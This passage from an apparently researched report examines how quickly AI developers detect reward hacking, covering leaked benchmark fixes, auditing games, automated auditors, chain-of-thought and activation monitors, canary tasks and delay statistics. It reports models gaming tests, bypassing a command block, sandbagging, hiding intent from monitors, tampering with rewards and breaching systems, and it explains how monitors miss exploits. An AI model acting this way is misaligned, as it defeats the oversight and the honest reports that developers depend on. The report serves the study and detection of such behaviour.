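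Outsiders who can run the tasks can produce their own rollouts, as METR and Cursor did, instead of relying on what a developer publishes. This doesn't always require a large organisation. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes how a software engineer took on METR's most exploited task as a first research project. But outsiders can't check a company's private training environments this way, because only staff can read those rollouts.

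### Whether flaws in tests also affect training

A benchmark score is usually not a reward, so cheating on a benchmark doesn't make a model more likely to cheat again. But the same flaws can occur in training, because developers often build training environments in the same way as SWE-bench tasks. They copy a public project, reset it to the version before a fix, and reward the model if hidden tests pass. If they leave the later commits in place, the model can earn reward by copying them.

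The best evidence comes from the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model trained by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team knew about the SWE-bench leak and removed links to the original projects, along with extra branches and tags, from its training environments. Later in reinforcement learning, the model found new ways to get the fixes, by reconnecting the local project to GitHub or downloading the project again with other commands.

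The team kept internet access on because the model needed it to install software and read documentation. It added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a project and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and shows the model a message that the action is prohibited. Staff then read rollouts and concluded that they had effectively eliminated the cheating, though they did not report how many rollouts they read.

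The rule looks easy to get around, since a model could assemble the link from two pieces of text or get the fixed code from somewhere other than GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, its models searched web archives and package registries, which distribute finished software. The Qwen team's manual check could find workarounds like these only if they were common enough to appear in the rollouts staff read.

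Other developers also found the original leak in training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on uncleaned tasks tried to read later commits. The team measured these attempts by counting commands such as "git log --all" in the rollouts. Gui treats that command as ordinary engineering practice, so the count probably includes some legitimate uses.

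Some models also search for answers when none are available. Gui removed the later commits and blocked the network, but nearly every model other than Opus still looked for the fix in at least some tasks. Ludwig and colleagues found that three open models attempted to cheat about as often without internet access as with it. In one of METR's tasks, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. Gui thinks models learned this habit in leaky training environments. That's plausible, but the rollouts don't show why the models search, and a capable model might think of searching without having been rewarded for it.

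Benchmark cheating can be easy to suppress. When Ludwig and colleagues told their models to work out solutions independently, attempts to cheat on one benchmark fell from 59–91% of rollouts to 9–14%. Their instruction worked much better than METR's instructions to o3, perhaps because it named the forbidden sources.

Publicly reporting a leak can protect training as well as tests, as it did when the Qwen team cleaned its environments. But developers don't always act on such reports in time. *Maco-RL*, a November 2026 paper on training agents, reports that models had retrieved fixes from Git history both in early training and on SWE-bench Verified. Kahn had described the leak 14 months before the paper appeared.

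## Experiments that measure how fast exploits can be found

In most of the cases so far, it is uncertain when the exploit began. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an exploit in a model, or by training a small model in an environment with a known flaw, and then checking whether a person or a monitor finds it. But few of these experiments measure time. Most report how often a method finds the exploit with a fixed amount of effort, or how well it distinguishes exploits from honest work. The few that follow an exploit as it develops measure its progress in training steps rather than days.

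### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested its own researchers in what it called an auditing game. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then looked for it, and three found it.

The objective was to exploit the biases of a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training in place of human raters. The game used about 50 invented biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from an openly available one in three stages:

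1. The model trained on invented documents about a study that had supposedly discovered the biases.
2. It trained on pairs of answers, learning to prefer the one that exploited more biases. The team left five biases out of this stage.
3. It trained on conversations in which an interrogator tried to make it confess, learning to prefer answers that gave nothing away.

The rebuilt model also exploited the five biases missing from the second stage, so it had apparently learned to please the reward model in general. This makes an audit harder, because spotting one odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe for onion soup, is only a first step. To recognise the exploit, an auditor has to connect the chocolate with needless decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote, and realise that one objective explains them all. OpenAI was in a similar position in November 2025, when it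 had counted the goblins but did not know what caused them.

Questioning such a model directly reveals little, because it has been trained to resist such questions. Indirect probing worked better on Anthropic's original model. When researchers made it write the user's next message instead of its own answer, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a text that described "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. A 95% chance of at least one revealing answer therefore takes about 250 samples with the first method and 25 with the second. A computer can generate either number quickly, so the slow part is devising the method and interpreting the answers. A method that works on one model also may not work on another. On the rebuilt model, both methods almost completely failed after the third stage.

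Sheshadri and colleagues found a clue in the model's internals even when probing failed. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature became active wherever the rebuilt model exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. It was also active on the invented documents about the biases, but it responded to chemistry and technology too. The team already knew what it was looking for, and wasn't sure that the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

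Searching the training data can be very effective in this game because the invented documents describe the biases outright. An auditor who notices the chocolate bias can find the explanation by searching for documents that mention chocolate. Real exploits rarely come with such documents. OpenAI, for example, had no text explaining that its Nerdy reward favoured goblins, and had to compare reward scores instead. The game therefore probably makes data search look more useful than it would be for an exploit that arose by accident.

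### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play a game like this only once because they then know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agents often fixated on an early idea. When another agent combined the findings of many agents working in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers found that tools for studying the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the objective.

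The improvement is smaller than it sounds. If four agents worked independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^4 \approx 43\%$$

Running many agents and combining their answers worked about as well as running four and knowing which one was right. Perhaps the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining step failed to pick out the correct answer. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

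Another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations. A person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so some of the delay moves from getting the first signal to recognising the behaviour.

The largest test of automated auditors so far is from 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 versions of an open model. Most versions would not admit to their behaviour when asked. An agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. Some of the results were:

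| What the agent could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from an automated auditing tool called Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that writes varied texts for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that changes the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse overall than the best tools that only used its text. Several tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored, confused with noise or misinterpreted. The team calls this a tool-to-agent gap. Something similar happened at OpenAI in May 2026, when staff saw the agents' message board and no action followed.

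The success rate also depended on the behaviour. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through ordinary conversation, because they appear in ordinary answers. It found a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64 attempts through conversation alone, but in 41 with the Petri transcripts. With those transcripts, however, it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60. A developer who relies on one method will therefore miss some behaviours that another would catch.

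The best tool's 58% probably overstates how well it would do on real exploits. It reached over 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned from examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't use such documents, so the models that learned from examples are probably the better comparison. On the other hand, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current frontier model would probably do better.

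Sheshadri and colleagues limited each investigation by length instead of time, allowing the agent to write 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 50 tokens per second, that takes about eight minutes, plus the time the tools need. An automated audit can therefore be very quick compared with the months that passed in many of the documented cases. However, the success rate does not measure when the developer will run the audit, or how long staff will take to check ten guesses of which at most a few are right.

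Audits of this kind also need to be blind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that deliberately do badly on tests, known as sandbagging. Several methods looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, which is weak evidence, according to the paper, that the methods would have worked during the game. The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have raised an alert before the Hugging Face breach.

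### Monitors that read the chain of thought

Audits usually examine a trained model, but a monitor can read rollouts during training. In OpenAI's 2025 research on monitoring reasoning models, one language model read another's chain of thought and flagged signs of cheating. Cheating can be easier to recognize there than in the finished code, because a program that returns fixed values might be a legitimate shortcut, while a stated intent to fool the tests leaves little doubt.

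If a developer subtracts reward for everything the monitor flags, the model may learn to hide its intent and keep cheating. The number of flags falls whether the model stops cheating or only stops writing about it, so the developer can't tell from the drop whether the exploit is gone. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in August 2026, when it added a monitor for escape attempts to its riskier training environments and modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

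Chains of thought may also be least informative when an exploit is new. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained an open model called GPT-OSS-20b on coding tasks with known loopholes and saved copies of it along the way. The researchers then searched the reasoning behind each successful exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Training step of the saved copy | Exploits examined | Share with no such word |
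| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | 4 | 75% |
| About 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| About 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

In most of the early exploits, the model seemed to reason innocently and write code that fooled the checker by accident. Its reasoning regularly mentioned the exploit only later, and even at step 44 the first word that suggested an exploit typically came 41% of the way through. A monitor that waits for the reasoning to mention an exploit would therefore tend to detect it later than one that checks the code. The result may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning, because this model learned by imitating exploits. A word search also misses suspicious reasoning that uses different words.

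### How accurate monitors are across datasets

*RH-Detect* combines examples from eleven public datasets that used different labels and formats. In its main test, six inexpensive language models acted as monitors, estimating how likely each of 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets was to contain reward exploitation. A false alarm here is a clean transcript that a monitor rated above 50%.

| Monitor | Accuracy | False alarm rate |
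| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without one dataset) | 91.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% |

The four strongest monitors with complete results did worse than their averages on the two datasets that contain long rollouts in which an agent uses tools, the kind of work in which many recent exploits have occurred. They were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on these datasets than on the rest, and the share of exploits they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks and labels, so length may not be the only reason.

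The researchers also tested how much the chain of thought contributed. They measured this by the chance that a monitor rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random clean transcript, where 0.5 is pure guessing:

| Monitor | Whole transcript | Reasoning removed | Reasoning only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 0.779 | 0.849 | 0.655 |

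Seeing the reasoning helped the strongest of these monitors a little, made no difference to another and made the smallest worse. However, the benchmark is not a fair test of chain-of-thought monitoring. Many of its transcripts are short answers to tasks that openly describe a flawed scoring rule, so the exploit is visible in the answer and there may be little reasoning to read. Reasoning would probably help monitors more on long agent rollouts with ambiguous actions.

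Training a monitor on known exploits doesn't reliably prepare it for new ones. The team held out each of the six datasets in turn, trained the small Qwen model on the other five, and tested it on the one held out. The score rose on five of the held-out datasets, once from 0.745 to 0.984, but fell on the sixth from 0.869 to 0.729. A developer who tested the monitor only on familiar exploits would have missed that failure.

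### From accuracy to delay

Under some assumptions, an accuracy figure can be converted into a number of training steps. Exploits are usually rare at first, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Suppose one rollout in a thousand contains an exploit and the monitor is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. If about half of the benchmark's transcripts were exploits, the monitor's benchmark results imply that it catches about 89% of them. Among 59,000 rollouts, roughly the average for a run in the SimHack experiments, it would correctly flag about 53 and falsely flag about 1,300. A person checking the flagged rollouts in random order would typically read about two dozen before finding an exploit, and might well give up on the monitor, much as Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags.

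But a developer doesn't have to judge every flag to see that something has changed. If the monitor's false alarm rate is known and steady, a rise in the overall share of flagged rollouts is itself a signal. Write $q$ for the false alarm rate, $r$ for the share of exploits the monitor catches, $n$ for the number of rollouts per training step and $h$ for the share of rollouts with an exploit. The number of steps $k$ before the extra flags exceed three standard deviations of the usual random variation is roughly

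$$k \approx \frac{9\,q(1-q)}{n\,(r-q)^2\,h^2}$$

With 256 rollouts per step, the default in the SimHack experiments, this gives:

| Share of rollouts with an exploit | Steps needed with a 2.2% false alarm rate | Steps needed with a 35.3% false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 13 |
| 1% | 10 | About 310 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 31,000 |

The better monitor would almost immediately reveal an exploit that appears in 5% of rollouts. Even this monitor would need about 1,000 steps to reveal one that appears in 0.1%, but by then the exploit will often have become more common. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because a model's style changes during training and the false alarm rate probably changes too. It also covers only exploits that the monitor can recognise. For the goblin metaphors, $r$ would have been close to zero, so the monitor would not have revealed them however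 many steps training ran.

### Monitors that read internal activity

A monitor can also read the activity inside the network while the model is still writing. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained one version of each of three small open models on ordinary answers and another on reward exploitation. The monitor then worked as follows:

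1. It recorded the internal activity of several layers of the network for every token.
2. A sparse autoencoder turned this activity into features.
3. A simple classifier, trained on the two versions, estimated from the features how likely exploitation was at each token.
4. The monitor averaged these estimates over the whole answer, or over the chain of thought if there was one, and flagged the answer if the average reached 50%.

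The researchers tested the monitor on model versions it had not seen, whose training data contained between 5% and 90% exploits. They compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which judged the finished answers. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of exploits it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The researchers did not report a false alarm rate for these versions, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of *RH-Detect*. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers, so some of the monitor's apparent mistakes may be correct verdicts.

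The average estimate generally rose with the share of exploits in the training data, so a developer could in principle track it during training and see a tendency to exploit grow before anyone had confirmed an exploit. Within an answer, the signal was strongest early in the chain of thought for Llama and late for Qwen, so a monitor that read only the beginning would suit Llama better. This timing is on a scale of seconds. It could help to stop a bad answer halfway, but it does not show how many days of training would pass before a developer noticed the exploit.

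These results look better than those of the internal tools in *AuditBench*, probably because the task was easier. Wilhelm and colleagues had examples of the behaviour and trained a classifier to find more of it, whereas the *AuditBench* agent had to work out what the behaviour was. Reading internal activity currently seems more useful for tracking a known exploit than for discovering a new one.

### Deliberately exploitable test tasks

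Developers can also include test tasks that are easy to exploit, which EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* calls canaries. A model with a growing tendency to cheat should exploit the canaries, and so reveal that tendency, before it finds harder exploits elsewhere.

EleutherAI's collection had about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each problem had two checkers, one with a known flaw and one without. A solution that passed only the flawed checker had probably exploited the flaw, so exploits could be counted without reading the rollouts. Some honest but faulty attempts also passed only the flawed checker, which made the count slightly too high. With a second checker like this, the developer in the postage example would have seen special-cased passes separately from the first day.

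Canaries only work if a model that learns one exploit also tries others. To check this, researchers trained four models on 13 of 26 types of exploit and tested them on the rest. When prompted to look for exploits, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited about 25% of the tasks, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. Canaries would therefore have given a clear warning about GPT-OSS-20b, but Qwen 3 32B could have learned several exploits in training and still exploited almost none of the canaries.

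Running the same canaries on copies of the model saved during training can also help show when exploitation began. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* used a very simple task with a hint that an odd number would earn more reward. A copy from late in a reinforcement learning run followed the hint more often than either an early copy or the released version of OpenAI's o3. The model did not follow the hint when the number was described as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just copying whatever the prompt mentioned. If the released model is better behaved than the copies from training, a developer who tests only the released model may underestimate what the model learned from the reward.

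Impossible tasks can also serve as canaries. After the cybersecurity incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. The exercise has no solution within the permitted limits, so a model can succeed only by exceeding them. The exercise recreates a known cause of misconduct, but Anthropic added it only after the misconduct had occurred.

A model might recognise a canary as a test and behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, looked for this effect by giving an automated auditor code, tools and instructions from actual use. This raised the score of audits for reward exploitation from 4.6% to 32.8% on their measure of how hard an audit is to distinguish from real work, but did not significantly change the rate of exploitation. The result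 is reassuring about simple test tasks, but the improved audits were often still recognisable, and a more capable model might react differently.

### Predicting the onset before training

Monitors and canaries can only find exploits that a model has already learned to use. Two experiments tried to predict them.

EleutherAI started GPT-OSS's chain of thought with a few words that led towards an exploit. It measured how often the model then used the exploit and how likely the model was to write those words unprompted, and combined the two to estimate how often the model would cheat on its own. In early training, the estimates were far too low, in one case by a factor of 100,000, because most early exploits did not begin with such reasoning. But their trend over the first few saved copies of the model correctly separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. The researchers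 caution that this was an easy test, since it mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on ordinary or unrelated material.

SimHack predicts the onset from a few smaller training runs. Its target is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts contain an exploit:

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}$$

where $H_t$ is the share of rollouts with an exploit at step $t$. Deng and colleagues gave models programming problems with one of two loopholes. In one group of tasks, the prompt mentioned that a function called "run_tests()" would check the solution, and the model could write its own version of that function. In the other, the model could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt, much like the postage model. Over 325 runs, the team recorded for every problem how often the model solved it correctly, exploited it or did something else.

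The simulator doesn't contain a language model. It keeps only three probabilities for each problem, one for each of those outcomes, and works like this:

1. It learns from the reference runs how an outcome on one problem changes the probabilities on the others.
2. It takes the starting probabilities from the new model's attempts before training.
3. It selects problems in the order the planned run would use.
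4. For each selected problem, it draws random outcomes from the current probabilities, as if the model had made its attempts.
5. It updates the probabilities for all problems and repeats the last two steps until the run is over.
6. It simulates the whole run 100 times, which gives a range of possible onset dates.

In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

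$S_t$ holds the probabilities at step $t$, and $B_t$ holds the outcomes just drawn. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each probability by its own factor. For example, if the simulated model special-cases the postage problem and earns full reward, the update can also make special-casing more likely on a currency conversion problem.

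For the main test, the team trained a small model ten times for reference. SimHack then predicted the onset for a model almost seven times as large under eight different training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between runs of the same plan.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight plans, which makes these figures look slightly better than they should. This is probably because exploitation never reached half of the rollouts on that plan, in which case the evaluation counts the last step as the onset. Without that plan, the error would be 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method, so SimHack would still be more accurate.

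Runs of the larger model averaged about 193 steps and 12 hours, or just under four minutes per step. At that rate, if the actual onset is at step 100, a typical error of 11 steps is about 40 minutes, which is precise enough to decide when to check a run closely. However, steps in a frontier developer's training take different amounts of time, and nobody has published a test of SimHack at that scale.

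Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four problem orders that would delay exploits. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, tended to bring the onset forward, which may be because honest solutions that compete with exploits become rare once only hard problems are left. More attempts per problem also sped up exploitation, since the model was more likely to find the loophole by chance. A model that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner.

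Delaying the onset gives a developer more time to find the exploit, but SimHack doesn't find it. The reference runs need a detector that labels every rollout, and in these experiments much of the labeling relied on hidden tests. Without a detector for an exploit, the simulator counts it as honest work or as something else and predicts nothing about it. The experiments also used the same set of problems for the reference runs and the predictions, whereas a frontier developer keeps adding new environments.

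### Anthropic's model trained on 80 exploitable environments

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic tested what happens if nobody removes reward exploits from training environments. It trained a model of the same class as its large Opus models on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments. Monitors had caught a model exploiting the reward in some of these environments during a real training run, and reviewers had found that exploitation was possible in the rest.

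The training produced a model strongly inclined to seek high scores. According to Anthropic, it tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Another language model simulated all the systems involved, including those in the attacks mentioned earlier. The model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations.

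The experiment shows the harm that could result if developers took a long time to notice exploitation, though it does not measure how long they take. Anthropic selected 80 environments known to be exploitable, a much higher proportion than an ordinary training run would contain. It is unclear how much of this behaviour would result from a few flawed environments among thousands of sound ones.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found much milder effects than Anthropic did. Open models learned to exploit their training environments but showed almost no other misconduct. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them. The difference from Anthropic's result may be due to the models, the environments or the tests. If a model exploits its reward but otherwise behaves well, the exploit is harder to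 detect because an audit for general misconduct will not reveal it.

Some misconduct may also appear only when the model expects a grader. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model could easily pass an audit of ordinary conversations, where it has no reason to expect a grader. Anthropic's regular audits did not show how severe the misconduct was in its cybersecurity tests that summer, but there is no clear evidence that those models were reward-seeking. A more direct check would be to give a model the same task with and without a grader and compare its behaviour.

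## The delays compared, and the effect of greater capability

Sixteen of the exploits described so far have enough dates to compare, with delays ranging from a few days to more than three years. In the table below, SWE-bench Verified counts as a system and its maintainers as the developer. Delays for ranking systems start when the measure came into use, although publishers may have needed months to exploit it. Where only the total delay has an upper limit, that limit appears under both parts. The table leaves out software errors, such as the reversed reward, and outsiders' tests that don't show when the developer noticed.

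| Case | Onset | First signal | Recognition | Onset to signal | Signal to recognition | What brought it to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoastRunners boat | 2016 | 2016 | By 21 December 2016 | At most a few months | At most a few months | Probably watching it play |
| Avida organisms | By May 2005 | By May 2005 | By May 2005 | Probably hours or days | Unknown, apparently longer | Replication rates that should have stayed flat |
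| Q\*bert | 2017 or early 2018 | By February 2018 | By February 2018 | At most a little over a year | At most a little over a year | Watching it play |
| Facebook's reaction weights | 2017 | Early 2019 | September 2020 | 12–28 months | 16–21 months | Data scientists' analysis |
| Facebook's MSI ranking | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | Spring 2020 | 4–8 months | 18–24 months | User surveys and publishers' complaints |
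| YouTube's clicks | 2008 or later | 2011 | By March 2012 | Up to 4 years | Up to 14 months | Clicks on videos that people didn't watch |
| YouTube's watch time | March 2012 or later | 2015 | 2015 | Up to 46 months | Under 12 months | Unknown |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Late March or 24 April 2025 | Before 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Up to 4 weeks | More than 3 days | Testers' impressions, then users' complaints |
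| Goblin metaphors | November 2025, possibly March | November 2025 | Mid-March 2026 | Under 1 month, possibly 8 | 3.5–4.5 months | A researcher's hunch and a word count |
| Sakana's kernels | Before 20 February 2025 | 20–24 February 2025 | By 24 February 2025 | Unknown | At most 4 days | Users who ran the programs |
| SWE-bench Verified | May 2025 or later, possibly 2024 | September 2025 | September 2025 | At most 3.5 months, possibly 13 | Under 1 month | An outside researcher's report |
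| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before February 2025 | Late in training | Before February 2025 | Less than the training run | Unknown | Monitoring of rollouts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 | At most about 3 days | At most about 3 days | Staff noticed odd comments in its work |
| Poolside's model | A weekend in 2026 | The next Monday | Soon after | About 2 days | Probably days | An implausible score |
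| OpenAI's cybersecurity agents | 8 May 2026 | About 26 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 18 days | 55 days | A security alert |
| Anthropic's oldest test incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 | 6–8 months | Probably days | A search of stored transcripts |

### Delays by group

When a delay is known only as a range, the median is a range too. Its lower end is the median of the shortest possible delays across all cases, and its upper end is the median of the longest.

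| Group | Cases | Limits on the median delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research runs | 3 | Anything up to a little over a year, probably days |
| Ranking systems, from the launch of the measure | 4 | 29–45 months |
| Model releases and benchmarks, from release | 4 | 2 days to 8 weeks |
| Training and testing at developers | 5 | Anything up to about 10 weeks |

The ranking systems had the longest delays, even allowing for such vague dates. This was probably because their measures were also business targets and the harm built up slowly as publishers adapted. The delays in the other three groups overlap too much to put in order reliably.

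The eight-week median for releases is also a poor summary, because it falls between two cases that took three or four days after release and two that may have taken three months or more. The difference seems to be how obvious the exploit was. Anyone could see the flattery in one reply and the impossible speeds in Sakana's results, but a single goblin or a single copied bug fix looked normal.

### Whether seeing a sign or acting on it took longer

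Nine cases have usable dates for both parts of the delay. Developers took longer to act on the first signal than to get it in four of them: Facebook's MSI ranking, GPT-4o's flattery, the goblins and OpenAI's cybersecurity agents. Getting the signal apparently took longer in three: YouTube's watch time, SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's tests. The ranges for the other two overlap too much to tell which part was longer.

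The split of four cases to three is close to a tie, and two of the four are uncertain. If the goblin habit began in March 2025, or the flattery began with the version released in late March, most of the delay in that case may have come before the first signal. The result for OpenAI's agents is firmer, because it would reverse only if the exploit had begun before April, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not start testing the main model involved until 7 May.

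Some cases may also differ more in their documentation than in what happened. Once a developer understands an exploit, it can search its records for early signs, and a thorough search will probably find some. OpenAI's detailed account of its incident includes the sighting in May, so most of the delay counts as slow action. If a developer publishes only two paragraphs and mentions no early sign, the whole delay seems to be time when nobody had seen anything.

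Still, in the cases with early signals, people at the developer saw the sign and judged it to be minor or a matter for someone else. Forlini (2026) adds an example in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it discovered that its own agents were responsible.

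### Why the known cases make delays look short

A list of known exploits includes only those that someone has noticed, so exploits that are noticed quickly are more likely to appear on it.

Suppose that two exploits begin at the end of every month for 24 months. Developers notice one of them after 1 month and the other after 12. At the end of month 24, the quick exploit from that month is still unnoticed, so 23 quick ones are known. The slow exploits that began after month 12 are also unnoticed, so only 12 slow ones are known. Slow exploits then make up

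$$\frac{12}{23 + 12} \approx 34\%$$

of the known cases, although they are half of all exploits. The average delay among the known cases is 4.8 months, while the true average is 6.5. The median is misleading too, because most of the known cases took only a month.

If exploits begin at a steady rate, there is a simple correction. An exploit with a delay of $d$ months can be on the list only if it began at least $d$ months before the end, so each known case should count

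$$\frac{24}{24 - d}$$

times. The 23 quick exploits then count as 23 × 24/23 = 24, and the 12 slow ones as 12 × 24/12 = 24, which is correct. But the correction does nothing for an exploit that takes longer than 24 months to notice, because no such case is on the list. It also fails if exploits are becoming more common, as they probably are now that developers train on many more environments. A growing share of exploits is then recent, and among recent exploits only the quick ones have had time to come to light.

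This happened with Anthropic's test incidents. The company's longest known delay roughly doubled when it found the incident from January. Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI's disclosure inspired Anthropic to check its own logs. If OpenAI's agents had been caught earlier or had said less about themselves, all four of Anthropic's incidents might still be missing from the table.

Companies also publish selectively, describing exploits that became public anyway, that they fixed, or that make a good story. A developer would probably never report an exploit that it found after two years and quietly removed. This selection, too, probably makes the typical delay look shorter than it is, although companies may also leave out dull exploits that they caught within hours.

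### How survival analysis uses incomplete dates

Statisticians have methods for durations that are only partly known. They developed many of these methods for medical studies, in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. A researcher who dropped those patients would underestimate how long people survive, so survival analysis includes them and counts each as having lived at least until the end of the study.

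For exploits, write $S(t)$ for the chance that an exploit is still unnoticed $t$ months after it began. A case contributes to the estimate according to what its dates establish:

- If the delay was somewhere between $a$ and $b$ months, the case contributes $S(a) - S(b)$, the chance of a delay in that range.
- If the exploit was still unnoticed after $a$ months, it contributes $S(a)$.

The analyst then looks for the curve $S$ that makes all the cases together most probable, so even a vague date is useful. The goblin case narrows the curve considerably because its delay was between three and a half and four and a half months, while Q\*bert hardly affects it because its delay could be anything up to a little over a year.

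The invented example shows what is gained by including unnoticed exploits. Of the 48 exploits, 46 had existed for at least a month by the end, and developers noticed 23 of them at one month. The standard estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is therefore

$$S(1) = 1 - \frac{23}{46} = 50\%$$

The calculation correctly shows that half the exploits take longer than a month to notice. It needed no correction for a steady rate, but it required a list of the exploits that nobody had noticed yet. Developers have no such list for real exploits. They can create one by planting exploits on known dates, or approximate one by searching old records thoroughly. Anthropic tried the second approach when it searched 481 million transcripts.

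With the cases in the table, even the best method would give a very uncertain answer. Suppose the four ranking systems were a random sample of all ranking systems. The chance that all four delays fall on the same side of the true median is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 12.5\%$$

so even the whole range from the shortest delay to the longest would miss the true median one time in eight. For the three research runs, the chance is one in four. And these cases are not a random sample. They come from a handful of organisations, two of them from the same Facebook formula, and they are here because someone wrote about them. A figure such as "the average delay is 7.3 months" would give a false impression of precision. The data do support a weaker statement: delays of several months have been common even at well-equipped developers, and delays of a few days are possible.

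### Whether more capable models cheat more

Two benchmarks produced opposite results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. For instance, the description might imply that the right answer is 2 while a test requires 3. Models were instructed to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. A model that passes has therefore cheated, and this can be detected without reading its rollout.

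More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. Some models created a value that would equal whatever the test compared it with, or counted how often a test had called a function and changed the answer on the second call. Among the Claude models, however, the newer and more capable ones cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

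In SpecBench, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on programs of under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on programs of over 25,000 lines, meaning that the agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, however, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

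The two results are compatible, because the benchmarks put models in different situations. An honest solution always exists in SpecBench, and stronger models find it more often. In ImpossibleBench there is none, so skill is useful only for cheating. The overall rate of cheating depends on how often a model gets stuck and on what it does then, as in this invented example:

| | Gets stuck | Cheats when stuck | Cheats overall |
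| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model, ordinary tasks | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Stronger model, ordinary tasks | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Stronger model, harder tasks | 60% | 60% | 36% |

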